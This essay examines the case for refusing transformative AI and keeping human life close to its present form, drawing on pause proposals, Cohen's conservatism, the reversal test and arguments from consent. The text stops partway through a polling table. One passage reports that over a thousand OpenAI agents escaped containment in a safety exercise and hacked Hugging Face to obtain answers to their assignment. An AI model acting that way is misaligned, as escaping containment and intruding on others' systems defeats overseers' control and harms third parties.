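# Can an unwanted future with powerful AI be prevented? The case for keeping the world close to its present form

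## What is being refused, and what would be kept

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, and some aim to go well beyond that. Most of the argument about this concerns safety, meaning whether the builders can control such systems and what happens if they can't. A smaller and less organised group of people want human life to go on much as it is, and would turn down a future remade by AI even if it arrived just as its builders intend. These people can be called status quo advocates.

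### The technology

The broadest name for what they refuse is *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that changes human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Because readers tended to picture something much smaller, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, which charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution moved those measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. The dispute is about change on that scale, which is much larger than better search engines and fewer call-centre jobs.

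Two narrower terms are defined by ability rather than effect. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all such work. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than either. The difference matters to anyone drafting a ban, because a system might transform the world without being AGI.

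*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an Inside Privacy article, cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Many plans for stopping AI would in practice limit compute, because chips are easier to track than ideas.

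By late 2026 the leading AI systems converse fluently in many languages, write software, produce realistic images, and work as agents that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes in large groups. Most of the leading companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That summer the public had learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Such episodes keep attention on *loss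 of control*, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

### Three questions that run together

Whether the transformed future is bad, whether anyone can prevent it, and whether anyone should try are separate questions. Someone may think the future is bad but unavoidable, and so regret it and perhaps prepare for it, but see no reason to campaign against it. Someone else may think it is both bad and avoidable, but still judge that preventing it would do more harm than the future itself, through policing, conflict between states, and medicines that never arrive. In ordinary argument people confuse these questions, as when they answer "it would be bad" with "it's inevitable", which doesn't address whether it would be bad.

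The sliding happens among specialists too. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on a 2023 debate about halting AI, found that the participants could not agree on what a "pause" was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. One of them, David Manheim, came away convinced that nearly all the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. Those who thought alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) was going well opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. That is what one would expect from people who want the same future and disagree about how to reach it. A status quo advocate does not want that future, so no forecast about alignment, however good, would change her mind.

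### The world of 2010

In January 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as H.F. asked why we can't simply accept the human condition as it was before smarter-than-human AI became a serious prospect, with the world of 2010 as the model. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited means.)

Under the post's conditions, humans remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth for more than about 10,000 years. Nobody develops AGI, or governments ban or limit it, and AI never has much social or economic impact. Narrow AI, which does particular tasks, never gets far beyond its early 2024 level. Nobody uploads a human mind to a computer. Medicine extends life only modestly, so everyone grows up, peaks, ages and dies within about 100 years. Other transhumanist attempts to alter human nature through technology either never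 start or turn out to be impossible. No alien species or alien AI makes contact.

Some of these are matters of choice and some are matters of luck, so H.F. is describing a world rather than a policy. One can prefer that world without having a plan for getting it, which is why H.F. asked readers to leave practicality aside. The list also omits most of what a historian would mention about 2010, including nations, religions, wages, farming and the climate. It does require that humans stay the cleverest beings around and that a human life keep its familiar length and shape.

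H.F. argued mostly from danger, saying that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it and that accepting the traditional human condition would be an antidote to the risk. That argument alone would no longer apply if someone proved AI safe. But the list also rules out long life, which doesn't threaten anyone in the way a hostile AI would, so safety can hardly be the only motive. H.F. also seems to think something about the present condition is worth keeping for its own sake, but the post doesn't develop that part of the case.

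Most effective altruists H.F. had talked to called a future close to the present suboptimal or worse, and even Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of shutting AI development down, would not go so far as to say that AGI should never exist. The post cites a survey dated 5 January 2024, and by 15 January H.F. had added a note saying that, after the discussion, permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic and even a long pause in AI development looked doubtful. The note withdraws H.F.'s earlier answer on whether a future with powerful AI can be prevented, but does not address whether that future would be bad.

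### Forms the refusal can take

The mildest demand is a *pause*, a halt to frontier development for a fixed, short time. The usual example is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter called for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and left other research and existing products alone. Alexander reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend this version, although many participants had signed the letter. Some preferred to save the halt until just before AI becomes dangerous, and to let it last as long as the leading countries' head start allowed. Either kind of pause does little for a status quo advocate unless something follows it, because development resumes where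 it left off.

Under a *conditional moratorium*, the halt lasts until stated conditions hold. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be built safely and controllably. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *FAQ*, wants a ban on more powerful general systems until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. The choice of conditions matters because researchers could in principle meet a safety condition whatever the public felt, while people who simply don't want the technology can go on withholding their consent.

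The clearest call for a *permanent halt* comes from Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, which argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". It wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, starting with anything trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, and then lower the limit to 10^12. Its argument too is mainly about safety, though it adds that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence, a value that a status quo advocate would recognise. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that combines a temporary pause on advanced AI, lasting until a new regulator has its rules in place, with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

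A *capability ceiling* allows AI up to a set level, or of certain kinds, and forbids the rest. It overlaps with the permanent halt, since any halt leaves some level of AI in use, but its proponents usually focus more on what should be kept. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) is the fullest proposal of this type.

The remaining form would preserve the older way of life only in a *protected place* for people who decline the new technology, while others go ahead with it. This place might be a territory, a community or a set of legal rights.

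### Allies for a time

Most people who campaign for a ban want time to prepare for superintelligence, and would be sorry if the ban lasted forever. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold that rushing to superintelligence now would kill everyone. But in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that they would "consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and that both of them dream of transhumanist futures. They reject the choice between now and never, and favour later. PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prevent superintelligence from being built for 20 years and then move to a phase called Flourishing, with transformative AI under human control, longer lives and travel through the cosmos. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,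 which Yudkowsky founded, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The word "premature" in its title implies that there may be a right time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

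*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers who work on AI safety and those who work on making AI more capable both believe, as outsiders often don't, that humanity's long-term goal is a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree about how hard AGI is to make safe. The essay compares safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner oil and would get on well socially with the oil companies. The comparison is unfair to those now demanding treaties and bans, but it does explain why so few safety researchers say "never". Even the essay favors having more people pursue long-term progress by other routes, which is still far from wanting things to stay as they are.

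An exchange under *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how the alliance would split over how long a moratorium should last. One reader thought a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it". The reader argued that an indefinite one would require either stopping science in general or keeping every person and computer under constant surveillance, and that either would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of most of what humanity could become. The post's author replied that slowing one part of science might be enough, and that a halt well beyond decades would be very desirable if feasible. The author is an exception, and Stop AI and the Sanders–Casar bill are organised exceptions. A status quo advocate who joins the larger campaigns will want much the same laws as they do at first, but should expect to part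 from them once their conditions for lifting a pause are met.

### Which status quo?

The phrase "status quo" is ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the polling behind the Statement on Superintelligence found 64% in agreement and 5% for "the status quo", which there meant the race to build superintelligence. A status quo advocate in this report's sense opposes that race.

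*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) explains how "continuity" can refer to either a present state or present trends. For a measure of civilisation such as population, continuity could mean that the quantity stays the same, that its rate of change stays the same (the first derivative), or that the rate keeps changing as it does now (the second derivative). World population is rising, but more slowly each decade. Under the first meaning it would stay near its present level, under the second it would climb steadily, and under the third it would level off and then fall. Some forecasts of transformative AI extend the trend in computer hardware, so a person who wanted present *trends* to continue might get transformative AI as a result.

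The advocate must therefore mean to preserve the state of the world, not its direction. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations, and most people count that growth as part of normal life. At 2% a year it would multiply by about 10^86 over H.F.'s 10,000 years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, points out that there aren't enough atoms to support such growth, and expects stagnation, explosion or collapse instead. Only stagnation is compatible with H.F.'s world, so anyone who wants the world of 2010 to last another 10,000 years has to give up economic growth for nearly all of that time. Baum and colleagues also judge status quo trajectories unlikely to last into the distant future, but they rest this largely on slow astronomical processes, which matter much less over 10,000 years than the limits to growth.

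Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2022) observe that the "normal" to which people wish to return covers roughly a thousandth of our species' history, and that it was never sustainable. Its rarity need not worry an advocate, since rare things can be worth keeping. The choice of 2010 rather than 1950 or 1700 hardly matters either. The oceanographer Bruce Parker (2009), in *The Successor to Natural Selection in Humans*, remarks that the stories in our most ancient books do not seem alien to us, because the people who wrote them had the same needs and desires as we do. If the advocate wants to keep those needs and desires, 2010 is only a convenient example, since people in 1700 had them too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, lists features of the human condition that count as fundamental by almost any standard, among them whether machine intelligence surpasses ours and whether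 technology transforms human biology. H.F.'s conditions hold only those two fixed and let most other things change. On this reading, the status quo is a range of possible worlds, and electric light or the internet could arrive without ending it.

Today's AI is a harder case. Read literally, H.F.'s conditions exclude a world in which AI has large economic effects, so by December 2026 an advocate has to choose between keeping the world as it is and restoring an earlier one. PauseAI would leave almost all existing systems legal, and Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications. Stop AI would go back to before GPT-4. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, seem to want a limit that AI has not yet reached, but their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. If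 Brockman is right about Astra, some products on sale may already meet that definition, and the permanent ban would take away things that people use. The longer the choice is delayed, the more a halt would mean asking people to give up AI they already have, which is harder than asking them to forgo AI they have never seen.

Even if AI development were halted for good, the world would keep changing. Alexander expects a future without AI to be short and grim, with engineered pathogens the most likely end and collapsing birth rates among the slower causes of decline. He guesses that the chance of disaster or steep decline within a century is above 50%, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. Bostrom saw the long-run danger as population growth rather than decline. If social and economic conditions were frozen as they are, he wrote, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated",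 presumably because evolution would keep favouring whoever has the most children until the population strained its resources.

An advocate can accept much of this. Falling birth rates change how many people there are well before they change what a life is like, and later generations of ordinary people could respond to them. But genetic enhancement could remake human biology without AGI, so someone who wants to preserve the human condition, not merely stop AI, would have to refuse it too, and H.F.'s list rules it out.

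## Whether existing things have a claim to be preserved

Someone who would turn down safe genetic enhancement, or AI that works exactly as its builders hope, can't object that the technology is dangerous. She needs a reason to keep the present form of human life even when something better is available. Many theories of value rule out such a reason, because they imply that anyone who prefers the original to a better replacement has misjudged the two. The best-known attempt to give one came from G. A. Cohen, a left-wing philosopher who spent much of his career on Marx's theory of history and on equality. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when people could replace it with something more valuable.

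### Cohen's argument

It is generally agreed that some existing things have intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on who happens to like them. Cohen distinguishes a valuable thing from the value it holds. Classical utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the world as possible, care about things only for the value they hold, so they think we should give one up whenever another would hold more. Cohen thought that anyone who treats things this way fails to value the things themselves. Loving a person is different from admiring qualities that somebody else might have to a greater degree, and he thought valuing a painting or an institution was like loving a person in this respect. If he is right, people have a reason to keep valuable things that is separate from any reason to increase the value in the world, and they should sometimes keep a thing even when they could exchange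 it for something somewhat better.

The word "somewhat" matters because Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, though he thought we should still regret the loss. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes that we should replace an existing thing only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is its value, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight it gets for already being there. If x is 100 and Δ(x) is 20, a replacement worth 115 is not enough to justify the change, but one worth 130 is. An ordinary maximiser sets Δ at zero. Bader points out that Cohen leaves open how Δ depends on x. For AI, the answer depends almost entirely on the size of Δ, because the builders promise large gains.

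Cohen's main concern is *particular valuing*, which means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could break it up to make an Eve that everyone agreed would be finer. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should leave the David alone. Cohen's own example was All Souls College, Oxford, which he did not want anyone to turn into a better research institution if that meant losing its identity.

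*Personal valuing* depends on a thing's relation to the person who values it. A bride keeps her wedding dress rather than exchange it for a more beautiful one because she was married in it. *Acceptance of the given* is the idea that we should accept some things as they are rather than try to shape or control them. Cohen illustrates this with a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, until much of him is artificial. Cohen calls this "ghastly" and expects most people to agree, which he takes as a sign that everybody is conservative to some degree. Pugh and colleagues aren't sure that it is ghastly.

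### From human nature to human life

Cohen applied his view to human beings. He asked whether we should use genetic manipulation to get rid of envy, and answered that he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes humans the creatures we cherish. He saw two reasons to preserve human beings as they are: they have a certain form of value, and they are us. As Pugh and colleagues note, this means Cohen doesn't have to explain why the results of blind evolution should be special, which is a standard problem for people who defend human nature. On his view, if evolution had made us very different, that other nature would have had the claim to be preserved.

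But human nature could survive superintelligence intact, since people's genes don't change when a machine starts doing their jobs better. So the status quo advocate needs a premise that Cohen doesn't supply, namely that human *life as people now live it* is also an existing thing of value. The philosopher Jacob Nebel comes close to this premise in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). He reads "things" widely enough to include practices and traditions, and gives "our existing ways of life" as an example of what a change in human intelligence might degrade.

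"A way of life" is vague, so anyone who argues for preserving one has to say what would be lost. The best candidate is probably being needed. Most adults now do something for a patient, a customer or a child that otherwise wouldn't get done, or not as well. If machines did all of it better, people could still love one another, but much of what they do for each other would no longer be needed. Skill is a less certain case. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them, so skill can survive as a pastime, though a surgeon might feel differently about hers once it no longer helped any patient. People would also lose a world they understand, at least in the sense that most things humans have built are understood by someone. Superintelligent systems might make the important discoveries and decisions on grounds that nobody could follow.

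A way of life may not be the right sort of thing to have this claim. Pugh and colleagues object that what exists are particular humans, not an abstract "humanity", and that future humans don't yet exist to carry any value. All Souls may be a counterexample, since the college continues as its fellows retire and die. But the college also changes, which is a harder problem. Cohen wanted it to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Plumbing and electricity left it the same college, but a glass tower in the main quad or a gym in the chapel would not have. Pugh and colleagues call the acceptable changes "organic", meaning roughly that the thing's form and function continue and people's sense of its history doesn't rupture. An organic change can be fast, since an electrician could wire the college in a week, and a glass tower would still be wrong if it took decades to build. Pugh and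 colleagues admit that the idea is hard to define, but it gives a rough line for AI. Spell-checkers seem acceptable in the way plumbing was, while systems that did all the fellows' research would be more like the tower, even if the fellows still dined there and the buildings stayed the same.

A hand weaver in 1780 could have opposed the industrial revolution on the ground that existing things have a claim to be preserved. This is a difficulty for the advocate of preservation, because transformative AI is by definition a change of about that size. She should probably accept that the weaver had a reason to object and that the lost crafts deserve regret, but that the gains outweighed the losses. She then has to show that the loss would be greater this time. Her best argument is that industrial machines moved people into other work, while AI that outdoes people at everything would leave no other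 work in which anyone needs them.

### The reversal test

A preference for what exists may also be a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) reviews experiments that suggest people often make it. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half should have wanted the other gift by chance, but some 90% kept what they had. In another, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose their own service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for an option because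 it preserves the status quo. They accept that the students may just have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be an error.

Bostrom and Ord use the example of a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people expect the results to be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored sooner or build deadlier weapons, or because only the rich would benefit. Bostrom and Ord then ask these people whether safely *lowering* intelligence would do good, and hardly anyone thinks it would. If both changes would make things worse, the present level must be a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction does harm. Few points on a curve are local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were at one.

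The general rule, called the reversal test, applies when someone thinks that moving a parameter in one direction would make things worse overall. If she thinks that moving it in the opposite direction would also make things worse, she has to explain why no change to the parameter could make us better off. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and a lot of trouble with doors and clothes, so these *transition costs* justify leaving height alone. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that the transition costs would come only once, while the benefits would last. An opponent might say that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence, as it probably has for the ratio of heart to body size. They answer that evolution shaped intelligence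 for reproducing on the savanna, which is not the same as living well today. They also think uncertainty about the results isn't a decisive objection, because surprises can be good. A tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or jokes. Even on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, they say existing people would gain from a moderate increase in their own intelligence, and from younger people clever enough to cure their diseases.

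Since each of these replies involves a judgement that bias could distort, Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test*. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd for them to poison the water themselves to stay as they are. Letting intelligence rise has the same consequences as enhancing it would have had without the accident, so enhancement looks good there too. More generally, people may think that moving a parameter either way would be bad. If they would still intervene to offset a natural change in it, and would not undo that intervention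 once the natural change was about to vanish, there is a strong prima facie case for making the intervention in the first place.

### More or less machine intelligence

Bostrom and Ord wrote about human intelligence, but their question also applies to machine intelligence. If more of it would be bad, would less be good? H.F. and Stop AI, who would go back to 2010 or to the time before GPT-4, can say yes, so they pass the test. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may likewise pass it on genetic selection, since he would like parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they already do. But someone who prefers the computers of 2010 to those of 2026 probably doesn't prefer those of 1950 to both, and she has to explain why she would go back to 2010 but no further.

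Most people would say that neither more nor less is good. Transition costs support this view only weakly. Retraining workers and rewriting laws is expensive, but it happens once, so the expense is a reason to spread the change over a decade or two rather than refuse it.

The size of the change helps them more. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Superintelligence is about as large a change as anyone has proposed. The advocate only has to claim that the best level of AI is somewhere short of machines that exceed people at everything, not that the AI of December 2026 is exactly right. She can argue that better machines mostly make people more capable until the machines reach roughly human level, and make people unnecessary after that. If so, the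 point where further improvement starts to do harm doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. This argument supports a capability ceiling much better than it supports refusing every improvement.

The poisoned water argument is much weaker when applied to AI. Suppose a fault spreads through the world's chips, engineers write better software to bring AI back to its present level, and years later the fault clears. To stay at that level, people would only have to leave some chips switched off, which is nothing like damaging brains. An advocate of a ceiling on AI can readily say that they should. She has more trouble answering an argument from small steps. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a rise in intelligence, which leaves people far cleverer than today, and they ask at which point anyone should have stopped. A ceiling on AI has to fall at some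 step, and the steps on either side will look much the same, but this is also true of speed limits, which we keep.

Nebel answers the test more directly, with Cohen's principle. Raising human intelligence and lowering it would both damage existing things of value, so there is a reason against moving in either direction, and it is no coincidence that this reason favors the current level. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may still be stronger. The principle also does not apply where nothing of value is at stake. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right side of the road at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because people drive there now.

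So the advocate can explain why the present has a claim to be preserved without saying that it is best. Pugh and colleagues quote a similar thought from the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that a society worth striving for need only be "good, and worth loving".

### Bias, history or attachment

Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord restrict it to judgements about consequences. Nebel, like Pugh and colleagues, doubts this. If people have reason to preserve something, then an outcome in which they do so is in that respect better, so the principle does have implications for consequences. Nebel accepts that Cohen's principle supports status quo bias but argues that the bias is sometimes rational. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a Substack essay, argues instead that people are known to have an irrational liking for the status quo, and that the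 principle turns this liking into a theory. This is a reason to be suspicious of the principle, but it doesn't refute it. Evolution explains why parents favour their own children, and few people conclude that they shouldn't. Still, Nebel warns that people may use the principle to rationalise preferences they would have had anyway, and an advocate of the status quo could easily do this.

Other philosophers accept Cohen's examples but explain them differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that a consequentialist can account for many of them by counting historical significance as a source of value. Pugh and colleagues also suspect that history explains much of why we want to preserve the things in these examples. If Michelangelo had finished his Eve a moment ago and wanted to break it up to make something better, most of us would mind far less than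 if the David were broken up for the same reason. The advocate can accept this explanation, since few things have a longer history than people making a living by being useful to one another.

Quigley's (2024) *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* is less help to her. He argues that people become attached to the things that make up their lives and that severing an attachment is painful, which gives us a reason to favour what someone is attached to over what nobody is. But children who grew up among superintelligent machines would presumably become attached to that world, and the pain of losing ours would end within about a lifetime, when the last people who remembered it died. That pain might justify waiting or going slowly, but not H.F.'s 10,000 years.

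Bader finds a related problem in Cohen's version. A replacement gains extra weight once it exists, so people who should lament the prospect of a transformed world should be content with it, or at least neutral, after it arrives. Pugh and colleagues see no inconsistency, because the reasons people have depend on the time. In practice, this means the advocate's case weakens with each AI system that people build their lives around.

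The bias Cohen defends also extends beyond things that exist now. As Bader reads him, it covers whatever will exist regardless of our choice. If a transformed world is coming whatever anyone does, that world already has the same sort of claim as ours, and Cohen's principle gives no reason to regret that it will replace ours. The inevitability of an outcome usually doesn't count against the claim that it would be bad, but it can for someone who relies on Cohen.

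### Existing people, and existing evils

If existing things of value have a claim to be preserved, existing people have the strongest claim. Nebel recalls the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten children. The new children don't make up for the dead ones. Yet in H.F.'s world everyone ages and dies within about 100 years, so the whole population is replaced every century. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man, Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting all that he hadn't done. Edward takes drugs that stop his ageing and add thirty years to his life. He is conserving what already exists, as masons do when they replace worn stone on an old building, rather than exchanging it for something better. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view appears to favour extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations.

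An advocate might answer that the present lifespan is an existing thing too. But people could have said the same of the much shorter lifespans of the past, and, as Pugh and colleagues reply, this seems to have had no weight against the measures that lengthened them. On Cohen's premises, it is hard to see how the familiar shape of a life could matter more than the actual people who live it. The advocate does better to stop defending the present lifespan and say that medicine can advance without superintelligence, while accepting that more people would die if progress were slower. Concern for existing people also counts against AI to the extent that AI might kill them.

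The present also includes things nobody should cherish, such as extreme poverty and factory farming. Nebel excludes them because injustice and harm have disvalue, which he thinks usually matters more than preservation. Cohen went further and held that justice always overrides the conservative bias. Pugh and colleagues object that this could undermine his conservatism. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, meaning he thought it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. Being born with little talent is bad luck, so justice might require genetic enhancement. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also finds conservatism and luck egalitarianism at odds, but he keeps the conservatism and gives up the luck egalitarianism. He prefers the view that justice is about everyone having enough, which doesn't require redesigning anyone.

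Bader asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If an existing good gets extra weight in its favour, perhaps an existing evil should get extra weight against it. Then it would make sense to replace an evil with a slightly worse one, and once that one existed, to replace it in the same way, until everyone was miserable. Cohen doesn't say how he would avoid this. An advocate can restrict the bias to good things, as Nebel does, but still has to explain why existing evils should be treated differently.

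With that restriction, the principle protects certain goods in the present world and leaves people free to reform the rest. Whether they can do so without transformative AI is a factual question. They could already end factory farming by changing what they eat, and they don't need more intelligence to do it. The advocate's case is weaker for poverty, because new technology has done much to reduce it, and she may have to accept that some people would stay poor for longer.

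### Replacement by AI

Cohen's argument would block a conclusion that some philosophers accept. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the premise that we have strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations whenever this requires only a fairly small sacrifice from us. He thinks it plausible that we will soon be able to create artificially intelligent creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. We could then make creatures whose lives go better than ours, and humans would compete with them for the planet's resources. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Since the sacrifice must be small, presumably nobody would be killed, and people would, for instance, stop having children.

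The argument needs the new creatures to be conscious, because a planet of machines that felt nothing would not contain better lives. If they are conscious, the argument becomes the case of the David and the Eve on the scale of a species. Cohen would say that Shiller treats humanity as a container for value. But Cohen's bias has a limit. If Δ is finite, Shiller can suppose successors happy and numerous enough that the value they add exceeds it. Bader thinks that Cohen should have given existing things a status that we must respect instead of additional value. The limit is a good reason to agree with him, since a status doesn't give way just because the replacement would have more value.

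Bernard Williams objected to the standpoint from which one would make such a comparison. Many people believe that it makes a basic moral difference whether a creature is human, and some philosophers call this a prejudice akin to racism or sexism. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in 2002, Williams argued that these critics are deeply mistaken and project human attitudes onto the universe. He held that humans matter a great deal from our own point of view, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which they matter more or less than other creatures. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, he wrote, we mobilise to rescue them "on the strength of that fact alone". If Williams is right, only we are in a position to ask which beings would be best for the universe, and we have no duty to ask it as if we had no stake in the answer.

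The obvious objection is that a racist can also say "they are us", and there is no cosmic point of view on races either. Partiality for humanity therefore needs limits that rule out partiality for a race. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu compare partiality for humanity to the partiality that common-sense morality allows towards family, friends or country, and say that neither Williams nor Cohen developed the idea far enough. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* likewise proposes adding an account of reasonable partiality for humanity to Cohen's view. The comparison with families suggests where a limit might lie. Parents may decline to have another child, and may put their existing children first, but they may not mistreat somebody else's. Similarly, humans could refuse to create their successors without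 wronging anyone, but if conscious machines already existed, "they aren't us" would be a poor justification for harming them.

A human point of view can also support creating artificial beings. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give our lives more meaning, in part because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after our deaths. This is a reason to want artificial heirs, but not to remove what already exists to make room for them. An advocate of keeping the world close to its present form can reply that ordinary children already meet the need, as long as people keep having enough of them.

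## Whether it matters that people have not agreed

Only people who share some of Cohen's attachment to what exists will find his principle persuasive. An argument from consent doesn't depend on that attachment. A patient may refuse an operation that would do her good, and a surgeon who goes ahead anyway wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, someone could think a future with superintelligence might well be better than the present and still hold that its builders have no right to bring it about without people's consent.

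The argument is that a vast, irreversible and inescapable change needs the agreement of the people it affects. Superintelligence would be such a change, and those people have not agreed to it, so no company or state may impose it on them.

The argument is limited to changes that are permanent and reach everybody, because most inventions need nobody's permission. A baker may open a shop next door to another baker and ruin him. People put up with this partly because such losses are limited, and the loser can usually recover or go elsewhere. A new tax is harder to escape, but the next parliament can repeal it. People can't try a permanent, universal change and then go back, and those who dislike it can't leave, so it seems reasonable to ask them first. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that superintelligence would be irreversible.

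### What would count as agreement

The comparison with surgery suggests that each person must agree for herself. If that were the rule, any one of eight billion people could block superintelligence, or a law against it. No large group makes decisions this way. A right to opt out would respect individual choice without giving anyone a veto over everyone else, but it helps only if people can really live outside the change, which the argument assumes they can't.

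That leaves some kind of vote. Democracies settle most things by majority vote, but they often require more than that for decisions that are hard to undo. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, even though later generations can repeal it. Superintelligence would presumably need at least as much support. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" but sets no figure.

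A high threshold favours whatever happens when nobody reaches it. If building superintelligence requires two-thirds support, the companies must wait until they have it, but if banning it requires two-thirds support, they may carry on until campaigners win that much. An advocate of consent has to explain why the builders should be the ones who have to win support, and her reason will be that people can lift a halt later but can't undo superintelligence.

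One could also say that voters have already agreed by electing governments that let the companies go ahead. Americans elected President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. But 67% of US adults disapprove of how he handles AI, and about four in ten trust neither party with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Many of his voters presumably had taxes or immigration in mind. Still, elected governments have the authority to decide many things voters never thought about. If Congress expressly voted to permit superintelligence, that would be a form of agreement, at least for Americans, but a company that decides to build it has no such authority.

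### What people say they want

A poll can't amount to consent because it binds nobody, but it gives some idea of how people would answer if asked. The most direct evidence is a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", roughly AGI and superintelligence, that mentioned both great benefits and serious risks. They then chose how each should be developed.

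| Preferred course | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
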